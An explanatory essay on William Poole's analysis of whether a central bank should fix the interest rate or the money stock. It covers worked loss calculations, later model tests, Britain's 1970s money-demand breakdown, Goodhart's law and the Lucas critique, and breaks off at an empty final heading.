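# Poole's instrument choice analysis and what it teaches about choosing proxies

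## Why the choice between interest rates and money depends on the shocks

Poole's instrument choice analysis is a result in monetary economics about what a central bank should hold steady when it cannot see the current state of the economy. The bank can fix an interest rate or the amount of money in the economy, but it cannot set the two separately. William Poole, then an economist at the US central bank, the Federal Reserve ("the Fed"), analyzed this choice in *Optimal Choice of Monetary Policy Instruments in a Simple Stochastic Macro Model* (1970). He concluded that the better option depends on which random disturbances dominate the economy, and on how strongly spending and the demand for money respond to interest rates and income.

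### One choice, and no view of income

The money stock is, roughly, the cash and checking deposits that the public holds. The interest rate here is a short-term market rate, such as the yield on three-month government bills. People hold less money when that rate is high, because money earns little and bills earn the market rate.

Fixing the rate is technically easy. Poole and Lieberman (1972) explain in *Improving Monetary Control* that the Fed can announce a price at which it will buy and sell unlimited amounts of a security, or it can step into the market whenever the rate drifts. But the Fed pays for what it buys with new money, and it takes money out of the economy when it sells. So if it fixes the rate, the public's trades determine the money stock. If it fixes the money stock instead, it has to refuse some of those trades, and the rate moves until people are willing to hold the existing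 money.

The other half of the difficulty is timing. In Poole's model, the policymaker cares about national income, the goal variable, but income figures arrive late. The bank can observe interest rates and money more or less continuously. If it could also observe income at once, and policy worked at once, it could correct every disturbance as it appeared and wouldn't need a theory of which variable to fix. With a delay, it must set the interest rate or the money stock now and accept whatever income results.

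Economists argued hotly over what that something should be. Poole, in *Monetary Aggregates and Monetary Policy in the Twenty-First Century*, looking back some thirty years later, recalled that the role of money in policy was "intensely controversial" when he joined the staff of the Fed's Board in May 1969. His 1970 paper sorts the disputants into three camps:

- **Fix the money stock and let the interest rate go where it will.** Some in this camp wanted money to grow at a constant rate whatever happened, which was Milton Friedman's proposal. Others wanted it to grow faster in recessions and slower in booms.
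- **Steer by conditions in the money market.** The more precise members of this camp wanted the Fed to push interest rates up in booms and down in recessions and let money fluctuate. Others watched bank reserves, bank credit or the general "tone" of the markets, though Poole thought most would accept the short-term interest rate as the best single measure.
- **Use both.** Poole called these people fence-sitters. His complaint was that they never explained how to adjust the two together, so that their position usually came down to a plea for wise behaviour. (He went on to give it a precise form, the combination policy, which holds money and the interest rate in a chosen relationship to each other.)

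The Fed's practice in the 1960s was closest to the second camp. *Open Market Policies and Operating Procedures* (Axilrod, Davis and colleagues, 1971), a volume of Fed staff studies, describes how the policy committee told its trading manager to maintain, ease or tighten money market conditions. The Fed then supplied roughly as much money and credit as the market demanded at a given short-term rate. In the late 1960s the instructions also included a clause about bank credit growing too fast or too slowly, but the committee used it only for small adjustments.

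Many economists at the time classed the money stock as an intermediate target, a variable lying between the central bank's tools (such as buying and selling bonds) and its goals. Poole called both the money stock and the interest rate instruments. He defined an instrument as a variable the policymaker can set exactly for all practical purposes, and he saw no reason to call the money stock anything else if the bank could set it where it wanted. He admitted that people may disagree about "practical purposes". A quarter of a century later, in *Monetary Aggregates Targeting in a Low-Inflation Economy*, he offered a more usable test, which is that the error in controlling an instrument should be small relative to the error in controlling the goal. Poole and Lieberman estimated in 1972 that the Fed could hit a desired monthly average for the money stock with a standard error of less than 1 percent.

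### The economy in two equations

The model is a version of IS–LM, the standard textbook picture of the economy at the time. It has two parts. In the first, businesses and households spend less when interest rates are high, since borrowing costs more, and total spending determines national income. In the second, people want to hold more money when their incomes are higher, because they have more to pay for, and less when interest rates are higher. Write Y for income, r for the interest rate and M for the money stock:

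Y = a0 + a1r + u  (spending)

M = b0 + b1Y + b2r + v  (money demand)

Here a1 is negative, b1 is positive and b2 is negative. The shocks u and v are random disturbances that average zero. A spending shock u might be a sudden rise in investment. A money-demand shock v is a change in how much money people want to hold at a given income and interest rate. The variances σu² and σv² measure how large the shocks typically are.

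Without shocks, setting the interest rate and setting the money supply amount to the same policy. Take made-up values of a0 = 110, a1 = −2, b0 = 10, b1 = 0.5 and b2 = −2, with a desired income of 100. If the bank sets the interest rate at 5, spending is 110 − 10 = 100, as desired, and people want to hold 10 + 50 − 10 = 50 units of money. If the bank instead supplies 50 units of money, the only interest rate and income that satisfy both equations are again 5 and 100. The choice matters only because of uncertainty. Without shocks, Poole wrote, it is a matter of "convenience, preference, or prejudice, but not of substance".

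In this crude model of the economy, prices are fixed, the coefficients a1, b1 and b2 do not respond to what the bank does, and the bank knows all three coefficients. *Monetary Policy Instruments* (1989), a discussion paper of the Reserve Bank of Australia, lists the fixed prices and the lack of dynamics among the analysis's deficiencies. For instance, if the bank never moves its interest rate, excess spending can raise expected inflation, which makes borrowing cheaper in real terms and raises spending again. Poole and Lieberman also acknowledged this danger when the rate is held fixed over the long run. The result below applies to a single period, between when the bank sets its instrument and when it learns what income was.

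### What each policy does to each shock

Now let spending rise unexpectedly by 3, so that u = 3.

If the bank holds the interest rate at 5, income rises to 103. People with higher incomes want more money, and the bank must supply it to hold the rate, so the money stock rises to 51.5 and nothing dampens the boom. If the bank instead holds the money stock at 50, people still want more money, but the bank doesn't supply it. They try to get it by selling bills, which drives the interest rate up to 5.5. The higher rate discourages some spending, and income settles at 102. A fixed money stock therefore dampens spending shocks, even if nobody at the bank knows that a shock has occurred.

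Suppose instead that people want to hold 3 more units of money, so that v = 3, with no shock to spending. Under a fixed money stock, the same competition for money raises the rate to 6, and income falls to 98 even though there was no boom to restrain. Under a fixed interest rate, the bank supplies the 3 extra units, so the rate stays at 5 and the disturbance in the money market leaves income at 100.

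The bank sees only a rising interest rate or, if it has fixed the rate, a rising money stock. Either shock could be the cause, so the bank has to pick a policy for the mixture of shocks it expects.

### The expected losses

Poole compared the two policies by their expected loss, the average squared gap between actual income Y and desired income Yf. Squaring the gap treats overshooting and undershooting alike and penalises large misses more than proportionally. Income above the desired level counts as a loss because it puts upward pressure on prices or misallocates resources.

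The choice of instrument should be judged by its average results, because a central bank that fixes the wrong variable may still have a good year. In his chapter for Axilrod and colleagues, which explains the theory mostly in words, Poole compared policy to betting on the color of a ball drawn from an urn with nine black balls and one red. Someone who bets on red at even odds has made a foolish bet even if red is drawn.

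Under an interest-rate policy the bank sets r at the level that would give Yf without shocks. Income is then Yf + u. The money-demand shock does not appear at all, and the expected loss is

Lr = σu²

Under a money-stock policy the interest rate is free, so the money-demand equation determines it: r = (M − b0 − b1Y − v)/b2. Putting this into the spending equation and collecting the terms in Y gives

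(a1b1 + b2)Y = a0b2 + a1(M − b0) + b2u − a1v

The bank chooses M so that income would equal Yf if both shocks were zero. What remains is the miss:

Y − Yf = (b2u − a1v)/(a1b1 + b2)

Square this and take the average. If the two shocks are uncorrelated, the cross term vanishes and

LM = (a1²σv² + b2²σu²)/(a1b1 + b2)²

(Each instrument's best setting is the same with shocks as without them. The choice of instrument affects only how widely income scatters around Yf.)

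Money is the better instrument when LM is smaller than Lr. Multiplying out, that means a1²σv² + b2²σu² < (a1²b1² + 2a1b1b2 + b2²)σu². The b2²σu² terms cancel, and dividing by a1²σu² leaves the condition

σv²/σu² < b1² + 2b1b2/a1

The left side is the size of money-demand shocks relative to spending shocks. The right side is a threshold that depends only on slopes, which measure how strongly the parts of the economy respond to one another.

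With the numbers from before (a1 = −2, b1 = 0.5, b2 = −2) the threshold is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. Take a spending-shock case, in which spending shocks have variance 4 and money-demand shocks variance 1, and a money-shock case with the variances the other way round:

| | σu² | σv² | σv²/σu² | Loss, rate fixed | Loss, money fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending-shock case | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 4 | 2.22 |
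| Money-shock case | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2.22 |

Fixing money cuts the loss by almost half in the spending-shock case but more than doubles it in the money-shock case. The loss under fixed money is the same in both rows only because, with these slopes, two thirds of either kind of shock reaches income.

Correlation between the shocks can change these figures considerably. If people tend to want more money when spending is booming, then under a fixed money stock the extra demand for money raises the interest rate and partly offsets the boom's effect on income. In the money-shock case, a correlation above roughly 0.7 would make fixed money the better policy. If people instead want less money during booms, fixed money does worse than the table shows.

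The same algebra can account for errors in controlling money. Poole and Lieberman let the actual money stock differ from the intended one by a random error e, which changes the formulas only by replacing v with v − e. Such errors could in principle offset the other shocks, but Poole and Lieberman thought it much more likely that they make income less stable, possibly by enough to make the interest rate the better instrument. They did not think this should decide the choice, because the Fed could reduce the errors with little difficulty by reforming its own rules.

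### Why the larger shock does not settle it

The usual summary leaves out the right-hand side of the condition. In *Monetary Policy Instruments*, the summary is that controlling money is better when money demand is relatively stable, and controlling the interest rate is better otherwise. Poole and Lieberman's short version is similar. This is correct at the extremes, where fixing money is better if there are no money-demand shocks and fixing the rate is better if there are no spending shocks, but it can give the wrong answer when both kinds of shock occur.

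Suppose spending shocks have variance 4 and money-demand shocks variance 2. With the slopes above, the loss is 4 under a fixed rate and 2.67 under fixed money, so money wins, as the summary suggests. But if people are much less willing to give up money when interest rates rise, so that b2 is −0.25 instead of −2, the loss under fixed money rises to 5.28 and the rate wins. The ratio of money-demand variance to spending variance is still 0.5, but the threshold has dropped from 1.25 to 0.375. With money fixed, the interest rate must now move much more to absorb a money-demand shock, which disturbs spending more. Fixed money also dampens spending shocks more than before, but here that gain is too small to offset the added disturbance.

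A more basic problem with asking which shock is larger is that the answer depends on units. Income is a flow, so it can be stated per year or per quarter, while money is a stock. Restating the spending-shock case in quarterly income lowers the variance of spending shocks from 4 to 0.25 and leaves the variance of money-demand shocks at 1. The money-demand shock is now the larger one, though nothing in the economy has changed. The threshold corrects for this because it depends on the slopes, which also change with the units. It rises from 1.25 to 20, and money still wins by the same proportion. Poole used this freedom to choose units in a proof in his appendix, where he picks the units of income so that the two variances are equal.

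He also warned in 1970 that it is not enough for money-demand shocks to be the smaller ones. Yet in his 1971 chapter for Axilrod and colleagues, he called the relative size of the disturbances "the crucial issue" and argued that the slopes do not affect the choice. The two statements look contradictory, and the chapter is probably one source of the short summary.

The 1970 and 1971 results differ mostly because they use different measures of a miss. The 1971 argument uses diagrams to compare the highest and lowest incomes that each policy can produce. Under a fixed interest rate, the worst possible miss is the largest spending shock. Under fixed money, it is an average of the largest spending shock and the largest money-demand shock, weighted by the slopes, if the money-demand shock is expressed in units of income as v/b1. Whatever the weights, this average is smaller than the largest spending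 shock exactly when the largest money-demand shock is. The slopes therefore don't affect which policy is better, apart from b1, which is used to convert the money-demand shock into income. The 1970 paper uses the average squared miss. By that measure fixed money has an extra advantage, because two independent shocks seldom reach their worst values together, and the size of this advantage depends on the slopes. In the worked example, fixed money does better until money-demand shocks, in income units, have five times the variance of spending shocks. The formula based on average squared misses is the better guide, given that Poole himself wanted to judge policies by their average performance.

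In 1970, Poole leaned towards money because economists arguably knew much more about the monetary sector than about spending, so σv² was probably much smaller than σu². If σv/σu is below b1, money is the better instrument whatever the other slopes are and however the two shocks are correlated. But his preference depended on a judgement about the American economy at the time, as well as on the model, and that judgement could have been wrong. He later said that one strength of the paper was that it made the debate "less ideological" and more dependent on quantities that economists could in principle measure.

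Those quantities can change, and Poole noted that the best instrument "may vary over time if the structural and stochastic parameters change". In the spending-shock case, a central bank that has rightly fixed the money stock would have to switch to the interest rate if the variance of money-demand shocks rose from 1 to above 5, even though its goal and the behaviour of spending had not changed.

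## Combining both signals, and testing the result in larger models

Poole's second result concerns the combination policy, in which the central bank ties the interest rate and the money stock to each other instead of fixing either one. If the bank knows the coefficients and the variances of the shocks, the best combination is never worse than fixing the rate or fixing money, and it is better except in a few special cases.

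### Estimating the shock the bank cannot see

The bank can't observe income, but it can observe both the interest rate and the money stock. Putting the spending equation into the money-demand equation gives

M − b0 − b1a0 − (a1b1 + b2)r = b1u + v

The bank knows everything on the left side, so it knows the sum b1u + v, but not u or v separately. With the values used earlier, the left side is (M − 50) + 3(r − 5). If the rate is 5 and the money stock is 51.5, the sum is 1.5, which could come from a spending shock of 3, a money-demand shock of 1.5, or some mixture. Poole mentions a 1962 proposal by the economist Martin Bailey to tell the shocks apart by checking whether income and the interest rate move together (a spending shock) or in opposite directions (a money-demand shock). But that requires current income figures, which the bank doesn't have.

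It can still make a best guess. If the shocks are uncorrelated, the best linear estimate of u is k(b1u + v), where

k = b1σu²/(b1²σu² + σv²)

This is an ordinary regression coefficient, the covariance of u with the sum divided by the variance of the sum. The bank then sets the rate at which income would equal Yf if the estimate were right. Income misses by the error in the estimate:

Y − Yf = (1 − b1k)u − kv

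Squaring and averaging gives the loss under the best combination:

Lc = σu²σv²/(σv² + b1²σu²)

In the spending-shock case (variances 4 and 1), k is 1 and the loss is 2.00, compared with 2.22 for fixed money and 4 for a fixed rate. In the money-shock case, k is about 0.12 and the loss is 0.94, compared with 1 for a fixed rate.

The best combination does at least as well as either pure policy because each pure policy is a combination with a particular value of k. A bank that fixes the rate ignores the sum, so its k is 0. A bank that fixes money has a k of a1/(a1b1 + b2), which is two thirds here, whatever the variances are.

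The gains in these two cases are small, but they grow as money demand becomes steadier. If money-demand shocks had a variance of 0.1 in the spending-shock case, the loss would be 0.36 under the combination and 1.82 under fixed money. With no money-demand shocks at all, the bank could infer the spending shock exactly from the sum and cancel it, whereas under fixed money two thirds of the shock would still reach output.

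Poole reached the result by another route, writing the policy as a supply schedule for money and solving for the schedule with the lowest expected loss. He anticipated the objection that a bank cannot look at the rate and then set money, because setting money moves the rate. He answered that this is true of any supply schedule. The bank commits to supplying a certain amount of money at each rate, and the market settles where supply meets demand.

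In the spending-shock case, the bank's best schedule is to cut the money supply by 1 unit for each point the rate rises. A rising rate in this case is probably a sign of a boom, so the bank should tighten more than it would by holding the money stock fixed. In the money-shock case, a rising rate probably means that people want more money, so the bank should supply 14 more units for each point, which is close to fixing the rate.

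### A rule tuned to the wrong shocks

Suppose the bank has worked out the schedule for the spending-shock case, but the economy is actually in the money-shock case. With k = 1 the miss is 0.5u − v, and its average square is 0.25 + 4 = 4.25. That is worse than either pure policy. The table gives the losses for several policies:

| Policy | k | Change in money supplied when the rate rises by 1 | Loss, spending-shock case | Loss, money-shock case |
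|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate fixed | 0 | unlimited, at the fixed rate | 4 | 1 |
| Money fixed | 0.67 | 0 | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| Combination for spending-shock case | 1 | −1 | 2.00 | 4.25 |
| Combination for money-shock case | 0.12 | +14 | 3.56 | 0.94 |
| Combination for even odds | 0.4 | +2 | 2.72 | 1.28 |

Poole joked that his result let fence-sitters feel superior about not choosing between the interest rate and the money stock, but he warned that the formula for combining them is complicated enough for intuition "to be distrusted". He added that a combination based on intuition may do worse than either pure policy. Even the direction in which money should move with the interest rate depends on the parameters.

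The last row shows the result for a bank that thinks the two cases equally likely. For a given k, the expected loss is a weighted sum of the two variances, so the bank can average each variance across the cases and apply the usual formula. Its average loss over the two cases is then 2.00, lower than with fixed money (2.22) or a fixed rate (2.50). A combination can therefore still be worth using when the bank doesn't know the variances, and the damage in the mistuned example comes from being certain about the wrong ones.

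Errors about the slopes are harder to handle. Suppose the bank has the variances of the spending-shock case right and knows the normal levels of money and the rate, but people's money holdings respond only half as strongly to the rate as it believes (b2 is −1, not −2). The schedule it calculates to be optimal now produces a loss of 4.00, twice the loss under fixed money. Poole left this problem mostly open. He wrote that treating every coefficient as uncertain was "analytically intractable" even in a two-equation model, because the solution contains products and ratios of the coefficients. He recommended checking how the results change when the coefficients differ from their estimates by plausible amounts, as in this example.

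### Acting on uncertain effects

Poole referred his readers to William Brainard's *Uncertainty and the Effectiveness of Policy* (1967), which deals with a simpler version of the problem. A policymaker wants to close a gap g with an action P, and each unit of action closes an uncertain amount, with mean m and variance s². The expected squared miss is (g − mP)² + s²P². The second term grows with the size of the action, so the best action is

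P = mg/(m² + s²)

which is smaller than g/m, the action that would be right if the effect were certain. Suppose spending is 3 too high and a one-point rise in the rate lowers it by 2 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Someone who ignores the uncertainty raises the rate by 1.5 points, and someone who follows Brainard raises it by 1.2 and leaves part of the gap open on purpose. The expected loss falls from 2.25 to 1.80.

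The shocks u and v, by contrast, leave each instrument's best setting unchanged, because they add to the outcome whatever the bank does.

Poole's advice to be cautious comes from an extension of his model in which income also depends on income in the two previous periods. An active policy resets the instrument each period based on those figures, while a passive policy fixes it permanently, as in Milton Friedman's proposal for steady money growth. If the coefficients are known, the best active policy performs better. When knowledge is incomplete, Poole suggested starting from a fixed money stock and moving away from it "somewhat cautiously". That starting point is attractive partly because a fixed money stock weakens the effect of past income on present income, by a third with the slopes used here. Income may therefore settle down under a permanently fixed money stock in an economy where it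 would swing ever more widely under a permanently fixed interest rate.

*Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics* (Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf, 2026) strengthens the case for caution when policymakers have only noisy estimates of what their instruments do. The common practice is to treat the estimate as the truth. With one instrument, one goal and normally distributed errors, that practice has an infinite expected loss because the calculated action becomes enormous when the estimated effect is close to zero, a problem that Brainard's formula avoids.

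They also applied both rules to US monetary policy, using unemployment and inflation forecasts from 90 dates between 1980 and 2022. Under the cautious rule, the policy action was about 71 percent of what the estimates implied at face value. In 10,000 simulated samples, the two rules did about equally well at the median. But taking the estimates at face value occasionally led to very large mistakes, which made its average loss higher than the cautious rule's by 10.2 percent of the loss from doing nothing.

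"Doing nothing" here means keeping policy at its status quo. When there are several goals, it gives the best possible guarantee against the worst case. Montiel Olea and colleagues still prefer the cautious rule. With one instrument, its worst-case loss is only about 10 percent higher than that of doing nothing, and it does much better when the estimates are informative. I read this as support for Poole's approach of departing carefully from a simple base, though it doesn't show that fixed money is the right base. The result also doesn't cover the mistuned rule above, which fails because the bank misjudges the shocks, even though it knows exactly what its instrument does.

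Better data may not remove the problem. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (Vansteenberghe, 2026) reviews attempts to estimate how strongly inflation responds to slack in the economy and how strongly central banks respond to inflation. Each generation of economists obtained its estimates by making assumptions that the next generation relaxed. Poole's coefficients are different, but this history suggests that exact values may be hard to obtain for any rule that requires them.

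The shocks may be just as hard to recover. In Poole's model, the bank learns income one period late and can then calculate both past shocks exactly and build up a record of their variances. Vansteenberghe (2026), in *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty*, argues that even afterwards a bank cannot tell what share of a rise in inflation came from supply shocks (disturbances to production costs, for example). If so, the bank could not compile the record that Poole's combination needs.

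### Money as a target and money as evidence

In 1975 the economist Benjamin Friedman raised an objection to steering by the money stock that relies on the same inference. He restates it in a survey, *Targets and Instruments of Monetary Policy* (Friedman 1988). Most money consists of deposits at private banks, which the central bank influences but does not set. The money stock is therefore an intermediate target, and using it takes two steps. The central bank first works out what money stock would go with the income it wants if there were no shocks. It then acts as if hitting that money stock were the goal.

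The second step wastes information. Suppose the bank has been holding the rate at 5, sees money at 51.5 instead of 50, and expects the shocks behind this to persist. With a money target, the bank raises the rate by 0.5 to bring money back to 50. If it instead treats the extra money as evidence about spending, it raises the rate by 0.75 in the spending-shock case and by only 0.09 in the money-shock case. With a money target, then, the bank raises the rate too little in the first case and too much in the second.

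Friedman concludes that a money target is in general not the best way to use the information in money itself, let alone all the information available. Targeting money does match the best use of information in special cases, such as when money demand has no random part and does not respond to the interest rate. In an empirical follow-up, *The Value of Intermediate Targets in Implementing Monetary Policy*, Friedman tested money, credit, a long-term interest rate and other candidates. Most of them contained some information about future income or prices, but he found no compelling evidence for choosing any one of them as the target.

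By 1994 Poole agreed that there was "every reason not to employ intermediate targets" on technical grounds, though his reason differed slightly from Friedman's. Poole stressed that an intermediate target "adds a layer of control errors", because the bank's errors in hitting the target add to the errors in the link between the target and the goal. This problem applies to M2, a broad measure of money that includes savings deposits, but not to narrow money, which he still counted as an instrument. Friedman's point about information applies to both, because even controlling the money stock perfectly means interpreting the evidence in one fixed way, given by the k of two thirds in the table.

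Poole also suggested that a bank could manage with much less knowledge than his formula requires. He compared the bank to a driver who knows which pedal slows the car and presses a little harder if the car is not slowing enough. I think this is right for a bank that adjusts its instrument repeatedly, but the bank must see the results of each adjustment in time to correct it, and income figures come late.

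### What larger models change

Poole's two equations leave out most of the economy. In *Optimal Choice of Monetary Policy Instruments in a Macroeconometric Model* (1987), the Yale economist Ray Fair noted that nobody had tried the analysis on an actual econometric model, and he tried it on his own model of the United States. The version he used had 52 equations with random errors. He simulated 1,000 eight-quarter histories, once with a preset path for the interest rate and once with a preset path for the money stock, using the same random draws for both. The central bank did not react to anything that happened during a simulation.

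The choice hardly mattered for real gross national product (GNP), the economy's total output adjusted for inflation. Its variance under the money policy was 3.4 percent higher four quarters ahead and 6.4 percent lower eight quarters ahead. The differences for other variables were much larger. At four quarters, the money policy raised the variance of spending on durable goods by 63 percent, housing investment by 34 percent and imports by 33 percent. The variance of changes in stock prices was nearly four times as high.

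Output was less affected because some of these movements cancel each other out. A higher interest rate reduces consumption and housing investment, which lowers GNP, but it also reduces imports, which raises GNP. When Fair treated imports as exogenous, the variance of GNP at four quarters was 15 percent higher under the money policy.

He also removed the random errors from the money equations, the nearest equivalent to setting Poole's v to zero. The money policy then did better at every horizon, as Poole's theory predicts, but by only 2.9 percent at four quarters. In Poole's terms, one would expect so small an advantage if total spending responds weakly to the interest rate, because a fixed money stock then does little to dampen a boom. Fair concluded that the results gave some support to the Fed's use of an interest rate, mainly because of variables other than GNP. But he treated the estimated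 coefficients as exact and did not test a combination policy, so the simulations are of little use for judging the knowledge problem.

Other economists changed the theory itself. In 1975, Thomas Sargent and Neil Wallace showed that if prices can move freely and people anticipate policy, a permanently fixed interest rate leaves nothing to determine the price level. This seemed to rule out the interest rate as an instrument, whatever the shocks were. *Monetary Policy Instruments*, the 1989 Australian paper, argues that an interest-rate rule can still determine prices if it responds to some variable measured in money terms, such as the price level or the money stock. So the ranking can still include interest rates that adjust in this way, but not a permanently fixed one.

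Collard and Dellas (2005), in *Poole in the New Keynesian Model*, compared fixed money growth with a nearly fixed interest rate in the type of model that had become standard for monetary policy, where households plan ahead and firms change their prices only occasionally. They calibrated the model to US data for 1960–2000 and let the interest rate respond very slightly to inflation to avoid undetermined prices. Poole's ranking for output held when households were fairly averse to risk. In their benchmark, government spending shocks gave output a standard deviation of 0.63 under fixed money growth and 0.66 under the rate policy, while money-demand shocks gave 0.54 and 0.04. With low risk aversion, the ranking for government spending shocks reversed.

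Households were sometimes better off, however, when output was less stable. Collard and Dellas also measured welfare, which depends on consumption, leisure and money holdings. For money-demand shocks, households were better off under fixed money growth at all three levels of risk aversion in their main comparison, even though output was far less stable. When such a shock cut consumption, people also worked less, and the extra leisure partly made up for the loss. The welfare differences were tiny. Collard and Dellas also note that Peter Ireland had found the opposite with a less rigid interest-rate policy and different assumptions about money and investment.

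Dellas, Collard and Ertz found yet another ranking in *Poole Revisited*, using a related model with labour contracts. In their model, an interest-rate policy made the economy more stable whichever type of shock hit it, and also gave higher welfare. Poole's method of comparing expected losses still works in all these models, but his rule for matching the instrument to the shock depends on how the model represents the economy and what counts as a loss.

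## What happened when central banks relied on money

In Poole's formulas, the variance of money-demand shocks, σv², is a fixed property of the economy. But in Britain, the demand for money became much harder to predict in the early 1970s, soon after officials began to pay attention to it. This episode led to Goodhart's law, the claim that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers use it for control.

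### What the Bank of England knew in 1971

After Britain devalued the pound in 1967, the International Monetary Fund pressed British officials to take the money supply more seriously, according to *The long road to 1981*, a history of the country's monetary targets. Economists at the Bank of England then estimated how demand for money had depended on income, prices and interest rates, as in Poole's second equation. They studied M1, which is mainly cash and current accounts, and M3, which also includes deposits that pay interest.

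Goodhart and Crockett (1970), in *The importance of money*, reported that the demand for money was more predictable than the members of an official inquiry in the 1950s would have imagined, but "probably not predictable enough" for short-term policy. They also warned that a relationship from years when nobody was trying to control money might not hold once somebody did. Price (1972), in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, was more confident and called money demand equations "a useful guide for monetary policy". His data on M3 ended in 1970, and the banking system had changed by the time the study appeared.

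For six years the Bank of England had capped how much banks could lend. The large high-street banks also operated as a cartel, paying depositors 2 percentage points less than the Bank's official interest rate. In September 1971, a reform called Competition and Credit Control ended the lending caps and the cartel. The Bank now planned to restrain credit mainly through interest rates.

Charles Goodhart, who worked at the Bank, recalls in *Competition and Credit Control* (2014) that he had advised watching M1 because the reform could shift large and unpredictable amounts of money into M3. He also wanted to keep the power to cap the rates that banks offered depositors. In its paper to the Treasury, the Bank toned down the first point and left out the second. It reassured the Treasury that lending ceilings had had no detectable effect on M3, so removing them should not have one either. But that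 estimate came from years when the banks' cartel was in place, and the reform abolished the cartel too.

### Ten quarters of missed forecasts

The banks began competing for large deposits, which they had left to smaller rivals. They offered higher interest and issued certificates of deposit, which are tradable receipts for money left with a bank for a fixed time. They also kept their lending rates low to attract borrowers. At times a large company could profit by borrowing from one bank and depositing the money at another. Each "round trip" added to M3 without any spending on goods or services. M3 grew by more than 60 percent in the two years after October 1971.

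Hacche (1974), in a sequel to Price's study, tested how well the old relationships still held. He estimated equations on data up to the third quarter of 1971 and used them to forecast the next ten quarters. The test was fairly lenient because each forecast started from the actual money stock of the previous quarter.

The M3 forecast was too low in nine of the ten quarters, and in eight of them it missed by more than two standard errors. If the equation had still held, only about one forecast in twenty should have missed by that much. The largest error for companies' holdings of M3, in the third quarter of 1973, was over 11 percent. The M1 equation mostly held, with only two large misses.

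This pattern suggests that competition for deposits was the cause, since M1 contains no interest-bearing time deposits. Some economists argued instead that the demand for money had not shifted and that people were holding more money than they wanted. Hacche objected that this would not explain why M1 had behaved normally. When he added the interest rate on certificates of deposit to the M3 equation and extended the data to the end of 1972, the equation had only one significant error in the next five quarters.

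A stable relationship may therefore have existed all along. Taylor, in *Financial Innovation, Inflation and the Stability of the Demand for Broad Money*, fitted an equation to data from 1964 to 1985 and, after allowing for the interest rate on a new type of chequing account, found no sign that the reform had made the equation unstable. But in 1971 the Bank could hardly have estimated the effect of competitive deposit rates, because the cartel had prevented the big banks from competing on them.

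### Goodhart's law and its evidence

Goodhart stated his law at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975: "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he describes this as a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation. Money-demand relationships had broken down in many countries, and the breakdown seemed worst for whichever measure of money the central bank had chosen as its target.

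Some of that pattern could arise without any change in behaviour. Central banks chose the measure with the most stable past relationship to income. If part of that stability was luck, the relationship would tend to be less stable afterwards.

The British episode is not a clean test of the law either, because deregulation and the new attention to money came at the same time. The banks would probably have competed for deposits even if the Bank had not been watching M3. Canada abolished its bank cartel in 1967, before monetary targets became common, and its money measures then behaved much as Britain's later did. Hacche therefore drew a lesson about changes in banking regulation and did not mention targets.

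Historians also disagree about how much British officials relied on money at the time. Needham (2011), in *Financial Deregulation in the early 1970s*, describes the 1971 reform as "practical monetarism" and says that M3 changed from an indicator into an intermediate variable. But *The long road to 1981* finds that officials seemed to care little about any form of monetary control before 1975, and Britain had no public target for the money supply until 1976. Even if Needham is right about the intention, the government was unwilling to raise interest rates enough to control M3. Officials therefore put little pressure on M3, which makes it hard to blame that pressure for the failed forecasts of 1972.

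The "corset", a control that the Bank introduced at the end of 1973, is a better example of the law because officials put pressure on the measure itself, which made it less informative. The corset penalised banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too much, and its main purpose, according to an internal paper, was to contain the growth of M3. Some lending moved outside the banks to avoid it. When the Bank removed the corset in June 1980, business returned to the banks and helped push M3 far above its target. The government had aimed for growth of 7 to 11 percent between February 1980 and April 1981, but actual growth was 19.1 percent. Judged by M3, policy was much too loose, yet the economist Jürg Niehans concluded in a study of the period that it had been too tight.

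### A variance that depends on the policy

The British experience suggests that σv², the variance of money-demand shocks in Poole's model, can change. Under the cartel, the gap between the deposit rate and the Bank's official rate was fixed, so any effect it had on the demand for money was part of the constant b0. After the reform the gap varied, and its effects showed up as money-demand shocks in any equation that left it out.

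Take the spending-shock case again, where fixed money has an expected loss of 2.22 and a fixed rate a loss of 4. If relying on money raises σv² from 1 to 9, the loss under fixed money becomes

LM = (4 × 9 + 4 × 4)/9 = 5.78

The fixed rate is now better, because its loss is still 4. The combination policy designed for the original variances does even worse, with a loss of 10, because it responds to the money stock more strongly than a fixed-money policy does.

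If the extra noise appears only while the bank relies on money, its data will mislead it under either policy. While it fixes the rate, it observes a variance of 1 and concludes that fixing money would be better. After it switches, it observes a variance of 9 and concludes that it should switch back. The bank needs to compare the losses calculated with the variance that would hold under each policy, here 4 and 5.78. But it can't observe the variance under a money policy until it relies on money.

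Poole's shocks also average zero, whereas the British errors went in the same direction for about two years. A central bank that held M3 to its predicted path would have kept tightening throughout. That might not have been a mistake. Monetarists had warned that such rapid monetary growth would raise inflation, and inflation rose above 25 percent in 1975. Goodhart still considers much of the rise in M3 artificial, but he accepts that monetary policy contributed to an unsustainable boom. So the rise in M3 may have been a useful warning even though the equation for predicting M3 had failed.

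### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas published a related but more general argument in 1976. Goodhart had observed that relationships broke down but had no theory of why. Lucas argued that households and firms act on their expectations, which depend partly on how they think the central bank will behave. An estimated relationship therefore reflects the policy in force when economists collected the data. If the policy changes, people may behave differently, and the relationship may change too.

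In Poole's model, this means the slopes a1, b1 and b2 may depend on the choice of instrument. A firm deciding whether to build a factory cares about borrowing costs over many years. If the bank changes its interest rate rarely and for long periods, a one-point rise is important news and may reduce investment considerably. If the bank fixes the money stock, the rate jumps whenever the demand for money changes, and firms may learn to ignore most of the movements. Suppose a1 therefore changes from −2 to −1 when the bank switches to fixed money. The loss in the spending-shock case is then 2.72 instead of the 2.22 the bank had calculated.

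The response of money demand to interest rates, b2, can change in a similar way. A rise in interest rates normally makes people hold less money. But if they take it as a sign of further rises, they may sell bonds and hold more money, because bond prices fall when rates rise.

The bank could still use Poole's method of comparing losses if it knew what the slopes would be under each policy, but it can't simply take them from past data. Poole later identified a related defect in his 1970 framework, in which the bank chooses policy at each moment without considering what its future policy might be.

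### Why a permanently fixed rate leaves prices undetermined

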